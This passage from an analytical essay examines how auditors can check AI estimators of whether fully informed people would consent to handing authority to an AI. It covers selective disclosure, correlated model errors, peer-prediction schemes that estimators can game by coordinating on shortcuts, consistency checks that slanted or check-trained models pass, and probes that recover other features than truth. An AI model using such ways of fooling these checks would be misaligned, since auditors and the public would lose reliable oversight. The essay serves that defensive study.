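An owner can pass the expected-evidence and movement tests honestly and still mislead by choosing which facts go into the dossier. Suppose 40 facts about the mandate are relevant. If adults read all 40, 49% would consent, but if they read only the 20 that the owner selected, 64% would. An estimator can predict the verdict on the owner's dossier perfectly, and its predictions will pass both tests as evidence about that verdict comes in. Every fact in the dossier may be true, but the claim that its readers are fully informed is false.

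An auditor can use the expected-evidence condition to detect this kind of selective disclosure. If 64% is meant to reflect all the relevant facts, adding an omitted fact should leave the prediction about the same on average. The auditor draws the missing facts at random, adds them to the dossier one at a time, and asks a fresh copy of the estimator for a prediction after each. In this example, the prediction would fall by an average of three-quarters of a point per fact, which is too little to notice in any single step but adds up to 15 points. The draw has to be random because opponents of the mandate would add the damaging facts first, which would lower even an honest estimate.

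This works only if the auditor has a list of the omitted facts. Journalists, opposition parties and the AI's competitors can contribute to one, and the auditor can ask the AI to disclose what it knows. But if only the AI knows about a flaw in its plan, nobody else can list it, so a random draw from the other facts will never reveal it.

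## When agreement among separately built estimators is evidence

An auditor who cannot list everything the owner left out of the dossier can still ask other people to build estimators. The auditor can then triangulate, which means comparing estimates from methods whose errors should have different causes. If a company's AI, a university's statistical model and a newspaper's forecasting team all predict that most fully informed adults would accept the twenty-year mandate, the prediction seems more likely to be right than if only the company had made it. How much more likely depends on how often each estimator is right and how often they are wrong together.

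### What agreeing witnesses prove

Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, consider witnesses in a murder case. One reports that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and another that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but that is weak evidence that they are true if the witnesses conferred beforehand, or if all of them saw only the jacket and two guessed the rest. Independent witnesses report what they observed themselves, uninfluenced by the other reports or the facts behind them. Witnesses must also be partially reliable, meaning more likely to report something when it is true than when it is false.

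When n such sources all report the same thing, Bovens and Hartmann's formula reduces to

P(true | n reports) = a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ), with x = q/p,

where a is the probability of the claim before any reports, p is the chance that a source reports it if it is true, and q is the chance that a source reports it if it is false.

Suppose three estimators predict whether a majority of fully informed adults would consent to the mandate, and each is right 80% of the time whichever answer is correct. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.2 and x is 0.25. If the odds start even and all three answer yes, the probability that a majority would consent rises to 98.5%. The table shows what happens if the three may be repeating one source that is also right 80% of the time, such as a widely read analysis of earlier polls.

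| | Chance of three yeses if a majority would consent | Chance of three yeses if not | Probability of majority consent after three yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.512 | 0.008 | 98.5% |
| One-half chance of repetition | 0.656 | 0.104 | 86% |
| Certain repetition | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |

The 86% is much closer to 80% than to 98.5% because agreement is also evidence that the estimators are repeating one source. Estimators that do this always agree, whereas independent ones often don't, so three matching answers raise the chance of repetition from 50% to 66%. Past a certain point, more agreement lowers the probability of majority consent. If ten estimators all answered yes, repetition would be very likely and the probability of majority consent would be only 82%.

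### Why each estimator must already be somewhat reliable

Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a dispute over whether agreement among witnesses can be evidence when none of them is credible individually. C. I. Lewis held in 1946 that even unreliable witnesses can establish a story by telling it independently, but only if each has some individual credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that they need none, because enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Olsson later proved Lewis right under the usual definitions of credibility and independence. If one report doesn't change the probability of a claim, and the reports are independent given whether the claim is true, then two matching reports don't change it either. Michael Huemer, who had published a similar argument earlier, has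 since rejected those definitions and found others under which such agreement can be evidence. In the entry, Olsson considers the original definitions better established.

In the formula, a source with no credibility has x = 1, and the probability stays equal to *a* no matter how many such sources agree. A coin flip is one such source, and so is an estimator that answers yes to 90% of mandates whether or not people would accept them. For consent predictions, confirming that a source has some credibility is as hard as confirming the prediction itself, because no labels exist to support the 80% assumed in the example.

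Lewis's argument also depends on there being many possible false stories, so that two liars would rarely tell the same one. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) quantifies this for language models that answer the same question in many forms. If their errors are split evenly between two wrong answers, any answer given more than half the time must be right. With three wrong answers, the threshold is a third. If every error lands on the same wrong answer, as it must for a yes/no question about consent, no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right.

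The auditor can ask questions with more possible wrong answers, such as which of the mandate's ten clauses would put off the most people. If each estimator is right 80% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine clauses, two independent estimators that name the same clause are right 99.3% of the time. That is better than three agreeing on a yes/no question. But it assumes that no wrong clause is much more likely to be chosen than the others, and language models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

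### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more attractive than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they picked at random. This is still a problem for an auditor, because every estimator can make the same attractive mistake.

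Their other experiment is closer to predicting consent because the correct answer depended on human judgment. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the pairs by hand. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings correlated at about 0.65. An odd human rating affects every model's gap, so the correlation probably overstates how much error the models share.

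More capable models seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent yes/no estimators that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, they have closed half of the remaining gap to perfect agreement, and the measure is

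(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty did not seem to explain much of the rise. An auditor of consent predictions can observe how often two estimators agree but does not know how accurate they are, and so cannot correct for accuracy.

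Newer models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had language models judge which of two responses was better, and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. They summarized the loss of information as an effective number of judges,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five small models with two styles of prompt each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 judges, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

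The evidence from forecasting that separately built models share mistakes is weaker than it looks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, for probabilities on 568 yes/no questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors of two models correlated at 0.77 on average, while earlier work puts the typical figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts makes the errors correlate even if the models share no misconception. On questions with even odds, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors that correlate at 0.86. More worrying, all three models overstated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points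 on average. If consent estimators shared this bias, they would overstate consent, which would favour whoever wants a mandate.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 questions with four options each. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. How far that exceeds chance depends on how they calculated it, because when only two or three models miss a question, the most common wrong option will account for a large share of their answers anyway. The effect on voting is easier to interpret. The models were right 75% of the time on average, and if their errors had been independent, their majority answer would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 84% of the time. That is still better than the average model, though the best model reached 90.5%,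 and someone without labels would not have known which one it was.

Agreement is stronger evidence of a correct answer in some subjects than in others. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems, but did on 6 of 198 hard science questions. On one chemistry question, all four followed the same convention and gave the energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. Consent estimators could likewise share a convention for "fully informed", for example by all taking it to mean having read the official documents.

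### What would make consent estimators independent

Estimators trained on the same national survey would all miss the people who do not answer surveys, so the estimators need different data. Their methods should differ too. One could be a language model, another a statistical model fitted to past votes on handing powers to central banks or regulators, and a third a team that interviews residents. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best way to use five forecasts per question was to divide them among four different models.

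Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three models from Google did, so using different builders may add little independence. The auditor should therefore ask which training data and base models the builders have in common, and whether anyone trained one estimator on another's answers. Small, older models were more independent, and their errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. But the majority answer of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, so an independent estimator may not be worth adding if it is often wrong.

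Many copies of one estimator provide little more evidence than a single copy. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked fifteen models for rough numerical estimates. Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, whereas averaging answers with no shared error would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Letting the copies debate narrowed the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Consent estimators should therefore record their predictions before they or their builders exchange views.

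The builders' incentives also need to differ, because three companies that all hope to win mandates may all build estimators biased toward predicting consent. A prediction of consent is stronger evidence when it comes from an opponent's estimator. Suppose the owner's estimator predicts consent for 95% of the mandates people would accept and 50% of those they would refuse, while the opponent's predicts it for 50% and 5%. If consent and refusal are equally likely at the start, a prediction of consent from the owner's estimator raises the probability of consent to 66%, and one from the opponent's raises it to 91%.

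These estimators could still all use the owner's dossier. Their agreement would then not be evidence about facts that the dossier omits, so each builder should gather its own information about the mandate.

Separately built estimators could also share the owner's definition of full information, such as "one week with the official documents". Estimators that use different definitions predict different things, so there is no reason to expect their results to agree. The auditor should therefore first give every estimator the same definition and vary the data, methods, builders and incentives, then repeat the exercise with another definition.

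A language model would be a poor judge of how independent or accurate the other estimators are. Goel and colleagues found that nine models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges share mistakes. Past referendums could provide such examples for consent estimators, but estimators that make different mistakes on old referendums might still make the same ones on a new kind of mandate.

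### Agreeing about the right thing

Estimators can also agree because they all measure something other than consent. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed testing for this problem in personality research by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the results. Different methods should agree about the same trait (convergent validity), and results for different traits should differ enough to show that the methods can tell them apart (discriminant validity). A questionnaire on which sociable people also score as honest, brave and punctual may be measuring only how favorably they present themselves.

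The auditor could use a language model and a statistical model to each predict consent in fifty regions to two mandates, one over hospitals and one over the police. The table gives two invented sets of correlations across the regions.

| Predictions compared | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Same mandate, different methods | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Different mandates, same method | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Different mandates, different methods | 0.40 | 0.40 |

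In pattern A, the two methods largely agree about which regions would accept AI-run hospitals, and both predict a different set of regions for the police. This meets Campbell and Fiske's criteria. In pattern B, each method's hospital predictions resemble its own police predictions far more than they resemble the other method's hospital predictions, so most of what is in the predictions must come from the methods themselves. The correlation of 0.45 between the methods' hospital predictions therefore gives them little support, because the correlation is almost as high when one method is predicting consent to hospitals and the other consent to police.

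Two estimators might agree because both are predicting which regions like new technology, rather than which would consent. The auditor can ask them to predict that liking directly, then check whether their consent predictions add anything to it. The auditor can also make small edits to the terms. If both estimators still predict 64% after an edit makes the mandate irrevocable, their agreement means little. These comparisons can still miss a wrong target that every method shares.

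### Estimating accuracy from agreement rates

Under certain assumptions, we can work out how accurate estimators are without any labels. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to do this when several clinicians assess the same patients and nobody knows the right assessments. Their method starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority view. It uses that guess to estimate each clinician's error rates, then revises the guess by giving more weight to clinicians with lower error rates, and repeats these steps until the results settle.

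Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) used agreement rates directly. Suppose estimators 1, 2 and 3 answer many yes/no questions. Let eᵢ be the error rate of estimator i and aᵢⱼ the share of questions on which i and j agree. Two estimators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2eᵢ)(1 − 2eⱼ).

Three estimators give three such equations with three unknowns, and the solution for the first is

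(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

If all three are right 80% of the time, each pair agrees on 68% of questions. The right-hand side is then 0.36, which gives the correct error rate of 0.2. It also allows an error rate of 0.8, because three estimators that are each wrong 80% of the time would agree just as often. Ruling out 0.8 requires assuming that the estimators are better than chance. If they share a slant toward yes, that assumption could be false for the mandates that people would narrowly refuse.

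The assumption of independent errors is even more doubtful. Suppose that on half of the questions, all three estimators repeat one source that is right 80% of the time. Each estimator is still right 80% of the time, but each pair now agrees on 84% of questions, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. If they repeat the source on every question, the formula gives 100%. The method therefore overestimates the accuracy of consent estimators most when they share the most mistakes.

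The answers often give no sign that this has happened. Three yes/no estimators can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. Dawid and Skene's model also has seven unknowns, namely the true share of yeses and each estimator's accuracy on true yeses and on true noes, so it can usually fit the data perfectly even when its assumption is false. A fourth estimator would reveal some shared errors. Platanios and his co-authors also offered a version that allows for dependence by choosing the solution with the least of it, but there is no reason to expect an owner's slant to be small. Both methods infer the hidden fact that best explains why the estimators agree, which for a consent prediction could be either what people would accept or the slant.

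### Rewarding estimators for matching each other

Peer prediction is meant to elicit honest reports when nobody can verify them. In the version Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005 for people who rate products, each rater's payment depends on how well her report predicts another rater's. An auditor could pay or train consent estimators the same way.

In the simplest scheme, two estimators each earn one point when their answers match. Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be correct and that each estimator's private evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time. If one reports honestly, the other does best by reporting honestly too, since it then matches 68% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering yes. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither estimator gains by changing its strategy alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to always answer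 yes, and this earns them more points than honesty because they match every time. But this equilibrium is uninformative, because the answers no longer depend on the evidence.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a fix in 2013 that rewards two reporters for matching on the same question and penalizes them for matching on different questions. Honest estimators score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question on average, and estimators that always answer yes score 1 − 1 = 0.

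The repair fails if the estimators can coordinate on something both can see in the question. Suppose that half of all proposed mandates mention hospitals in the title, and both estimators answer yes to those and no to the rest. Their answers always match on the same question but match on only half of the pairs of different questions, so they score 0.50, nearly three times what honest answers would score. They can do this without communicating. Two language models trained on similar text may learn the same shortcut, or an owner who controls both could choose one for them. Occasional questions with known answers would penalize the shortcut, but a test of fully informed consent has no such questions.

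### When estimators disagree

If one estimator predicts 64% consent and another predicts 49%, at least one is wrong, provided that both answered the same question and it has a single true answer. A majority vote among estimators would be a poor way to decide which, because models often make the same mistake. Nor does a large group necessarily include a model that knows the answer. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions. Fifteen models guessing at random among four options would have included a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the result doesn't by itself show that the models collectively knew the answers, as Manrique and colleagues conclude.

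The two estimators may also have answered different questions. One may have assumed that people would spend a week studying the dossier, and the other that they would also hear from critics of the plan. The auditor can check by having each estimator predict under both accounts of full information. The table shows two possible results.

| | A week with the dossier | A week with the dossier, plus critics |
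|---|---|---|
| *Result A:* first estimator | 64% | 50% |
| *Result A:* second estimator | 63% | 49% |
| *Result B:* first estimator | 64% | 63% |
| *Result B:* second estimator | 50% | 49% |

In result A, the estimators agree with each other, and nearly all of the original gap came from using different accounts of "fully informed". More data or a better model would not remove that gap, and someone other than the owner should choose between the two accounts. In result B, the choice of account makes almost no difference, so at least one estimator is wrong about people, and the auditor should look for the fault in its data or method.

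Estimators can agree even when a question has several defensible answers. All fifteen models rejected the official answer to a Colombian question about when the criminal law begins to protect life, and Manrique and colleagues attribute this to contested legal doctrine. Without an official answer, nobody could have told from the models' answers alone that experts might choose differently. An auditor should therefore ask estimators for predictions under several accounts of full information, even when they agree at first. If the predictions range from 49% to 64%, the owner can claim that a majority would consent only by also defending the accounts that produce a majority.

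## Whether consistent predictors are accurate predictors

Passing the consistency checks would mean more if estimators that pass them also tended to be right. Nobody can measure that for fully informed consent, but researchers can measure it for ordinary forecasts once the events have happened. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored AI forecasters on consistency, without using the outcomes, and on accuracy, then checked whether the two scores were correlated.

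### Ten rules and a bettor's profit

The study extended the method of the 2023 chess and forecasting experiments to ten rules. To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues measured each one by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Republicans a 50% chance of winning an election and the Democrats 60%, and one of the two is certain to win. In the kind of market the researchers assumed, a bettor who moves a price from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't. Her best plan is to move the Republican price down to about 45% and the Democratic price down to about 55%. If the Republicans win, she loses 10.6 cents on the Republican price and gains 11.7 cents on the Democratic one. If the Democrats win, she gains 9.6 cents and loses 8.6. Either way she makes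 about one cent. For any event and its opposite, with forecasts p and q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The researchers counted a violation when the profit reached one cent, which is fairly lenient. If an estimator gave one voter a 64% chance of consenting and a 45% chance of not consenting, the forecasts would add up to 109%, but the profit would be only 0.8 cents and the pair would pass. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, which is a similar error, but the profit would be almost six cents.

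The study also used a statistical measure that compares the forecasts with the chance variation expected from a consistent forecaster that estimates probabilities by repeated simulation.

### How closely consistency tracked accuracy

The forecasters were eight older language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Most ran both with and without instructions to reason step by step. One set of 242 questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model generated another set of 1,000 from news articles. All the questions resolved between May and August 2024.

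Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. They left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. The table gives the correlation between Brier score and betting profit across the remaining forecasters. A positive correlation means that more inconsistent forecasters also tended to make larger errors.

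| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 (or 0, if higher) and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
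| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum (or 1, if lower) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

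The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, including by the statistical measure, where its correlations were 0.87 and 0.69. Negation, the most obvious check to run on a consent estimator, had a correlation of 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. Some results also depended on how the researchers measured violations. On the questions from forecasting sites, the expected-evidence rule had a correlation of 0.20 by betting profit and 0.77 by the statistical measure. For all ten rules together, the correlations by the statistical measure were 0.85 and 0.66.

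These figures come from very few forecasters. Even if the eight models in both versions counted as sixteen independent forecasters, the 95% interval around the overall 0.62 would run from about 0.18 to 0.85, and the interval around −0.36 would include zero.

A more serious difficulty is that better models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for news. Consistency correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, which is some reason to think that it carries information beyond general ability. But with so few forecasters, the difference between 0.62 for consistency and 0.55 for MMLU on the forecasting sites is too small to be reliable. The study doesn't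 show whether the more consistent of two equally capable estimators is more accurate, which an auditor choosing between them needs to know. Paleka and colleagues also cite earlier work by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

An estimator that always answers 50% would satisfy seven of the ten rules and fail only the "but" rule and the two conditional rules. On the news questions, those three had the highest correlations with accuracy, perhaps because a forecaster can't satisfy them just by hedging. An estimator that understood the word "and" but knew nothing about people could still pass all ten by treating every basic question as an independent coin toss, with 25% for "A and B" and 75% for "A or B".

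### Making a forecaster more consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be accurate, removing a forecaster's contradictions might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. It asks GPT-4o-mini a question and others logically related to it, works out the bettor's best prices, and returns those prices as the corrected forecasts. In the election example, it would replace 50% with 45%. The researchers repeated the correction up to four times.

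The corrected forecasts became more consistent on the rules used to correct them, most on negation and least on expected evidence, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that an AI trained to be consistent could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better.

AI systems that search for evidence are now competitive with expert human forecasters but still contradict themselves across separate questions, according to Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models are highly consistent on the listed outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. Because nearly every model passes this check, it can't be used to rank them. Nobody seems to have retested the 2024 correlation on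 this generation of forecasters, and Yuan and colleagues only cite it. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually allow a long-range test of the correlation.

Yuan and colleagues explain why removing a contradiction may not help. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and the correction makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, and with hard rules the smallest correction can never increase the total. But the owner of a consent estimator publishes one headline figure, which the correction could make worse.

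Their experiment compared several ways of revising forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the web, on 1,587 questions from 2026. In their own method, a smaller model read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of linked questions, and learned from past outcomes how to revise the forecasts. The table shows percentage changes from the original forecasts, so negative figures are improvements.

| Method | Learned from known outcomes? | Brier score | Violations of rules about sums | Violations of rules about order |
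|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without a reward for consistency | Yes | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without the forecaster's reasoning | Yes | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | No | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest correction | No | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the forecasts | No | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The reward for consistency made the forecasts more consistent but had no detectable effect on accuracy. Two methods removed every contradiction, and one of them made the forecasts less accurate. Access to the reasoning mattered much more for accuracy, presumably because it helped the model identify which of two conflicting forecasts had better evidence.

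A consent estimator can use only the methods that need no known outcomes. Averaging ten separate forecasts was the most accurate of these. It uses no consistency rules, but it still removed about half of the violations, probably because it reduces the random variation that causes both contradictions and errors.

### Looking for consistent answers inside a model

Researchers have also used consistency to try to find out what a model knows, as distinct from what it reports. An auditor would very much like to do this with an estimator that might be misreporting consent. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. It trains a small classifier, or probe, on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. For each yes/no question, the probe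 gives a probability p₊ that "yes" is the true answer and p₋ that "no" is. Training minimizes

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The left-hand term expresses the negation rule. A probe that always answered 50% would satisfy it, so the right-hand term penalizes answers near 50%. The formula doesn't use the correct answers.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' direct answers, corrected for any bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained on labels were right 83.7% of the time. When Burns and colleagues showed one model a series of wrong answers first, the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

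Swapping every yes and no leaves the formula unchanged, so the method sorts questions into two groups without identifying which group is "yes". Burns and colleagues chose the more accurate of the two assignments, which requires labels, although they describe a way to choose without labels in principle. If a probe divided a population 64 to 36, an auditor who could not tell which group was "yes" would not know whether 64% would consent or refuse.

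In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proved that any yes/no property of the questions satisfies the formula perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest, and set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. Both terms are then zero for every question. The property could be truth or something unrelated to it, such as whether a mandate's title mentions hospitals.

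The proof shows that such probes exist but leaves open whether training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes to detect whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead, some of them perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion. Standard statistical methods with no consistency rule gave similar results, which suggests that the rule had little effect and that the probes found whatever feature stood out most. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have similar problems, such as difficulty separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

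Later methods use more than negation to check consistency. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) searched for a coherent set of answers, using a score that rises when a model can predict each answer from all the others and falls with each contradiction. On school mathematics and TruthfulQA, training on the resulting answers worked as well as training on correct labels.

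The method did no better than guessing when the researchers invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, because the model had no way of knowing about this preference. People may also have many reasons for accepting or refusing an AI's authority that a model has no way of knowing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical analysis from 2026, describes the same limit and shows that seeking coherence improves a model when its predictions before the search already approximate the process that produced the data.

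Wen and colleagues also report a case in which people were consistent but often wrong. Five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their answers never contradicted each other, but only 60% were correct.

These methods seem to work especially badly on politics. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such methods could judge if politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct. All but one sorted the statements more by political leaning than by correctness. When the researchers mixed mathematics problems with claims about what society ought to do, which have no agreed answer, the methods were about as confident about those claims as about the mathematics. A consent estimator built this way might give a firm answer for voters whose consent is indeterminate,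 and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed where no labels exist.

### Quality checks for simulated opinions

The closest existing use of consistency checks on predicted attitudes is in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026). They wanted a cheap way to find out whether a language model could stand in for survey respondents before anyone paid for a survey. They tested nine models, some with extra training or with examples in the prompt, and none passed both checks.

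An earlier version, *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025), describes the checks on seven model versions, all now old. The models rated how harmful various claims would be to particular groups if false, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average or neutral person. The average person's rating has to lie between the men's and the women's. This is a weaker form of the averaging rule that can be checked without census data. Neumann and colleagues tried four wordings for the average person on four divisive topics: abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues. Mistral Large failed on every topic with every wording. A version of GPT-3.5 passed only on abortion, while Llama 3 failed on abortion and passed on claims about Black Americans.

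The other check compares the simulated opinions with what informed people already expect. Men and women should agree about trivial claims such as "A circle is round", and Neumann and colleagues expected them to differ about claims on abortion.

| | Gap on trivial claims | Gap on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | None | Clear |
| GPT-3.5, three versions | 0.20 to 0.38 | 1.09 to 2.09 |
| Titan | 0.19 | 0.30 |
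| GPT-4, Llama 3 and Mistral Large | 0.00 to 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.26 |

The models in the first two rows of results predicted a disagreement about trivial claims that doesn't exist, and the gaps in the last row were too small to distinguish from zero for either kind of claim. A model that predicts the same opinion for everyone passes the check on trivial claims but fails the one on abortion, so using both checks catches an estimator that the first alone would miss. For consent, an auditor could require a model to predict that people who would lose their jobs under a mandate are less willing to accept it than people who would not. This is a soft check, and an owner could object that the pattern would change if people were fully informed.

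The earlier version also checked whether a model's answers stayed stable when the developer updated it. When GPT-3.5 answered as a man, its average rating of claims about Black Americans rose by 2.05 points between June 2023 and January 2024. Men's actual opinions are unlikely to have changed that much in seven months.

Neumann and colleagues treat these checks as a filter, with only the models that pass being worth testing with a survey. An estimator of fully informed consent can pass the checks, but the survey that should follow is not available.

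### What carries over to consent

How far the 2024 correlation applies to consent depends on why forecasters differ in accuracy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained forecasters on resolved events and found that models with similar overall accuracy had different mixtures of bias, information and noise. Consistency checks detect noise much better than they detect a bias toward one side's answer.

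Two estimators might each predict the share of adults who would consent and, separately, the share who would not. The first has no slant, but each of its predictions has random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The second has random error of only 3 points, but it also has a slant that adds 15 points to the predicted share who would consent and subtracts 15 from the predicted share who would not. The slant cancels when the two predictions are added, so only the random errors move the total away from 100%.

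| | Typical gap between the sum and 100% | Typical error in predicted consent |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, no slant | 14 points | 10 points |
| Slanted, little noise | 4 points | 15 points |

The slanted estimator looks far more consistent but is less accurate. Smaller gaps would correlate strongly with accuracy among estimators that differ only in noise, but gap size would not indicate accuracy among those that differ only in slant. Unlike an AI that would receive the authority, the 2024 forecasters had no stake in the events they predicted, so there is little reason to think that slants of this kind explained much of the difference between them.

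The 2024 forecasters also had no special training on the ten rules. Once an owner corrects or trains an estimator to pass a known list of checks, its consistency score no longer reflects whatever made consistent forecasters accurate. The correlation therefore gives an auditor some reason to prefer the more consistent of several estimators, provided that their builders have nothing to gain and have not trained them on the checks. Checks on conditional questions deserve more weight in that comparison than negation checks.

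An auditor could also test whether consistency predicts accuracy for forecasts of past referendums, which are closer to consent than most of the 2024 questions. A strong result would still leave the slant untested, because an AI's owner has little reason to slant the forecast of a vote from which the owner gains nothing.

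## Wrong mandates that pass every check

A consistency check can catch a local slant, in which an owner raises one of the estimator's figures, because that figure no longer fits the related answers. A global slant is harder to catch because the owner shifts all the answers together, so they still fit one another.

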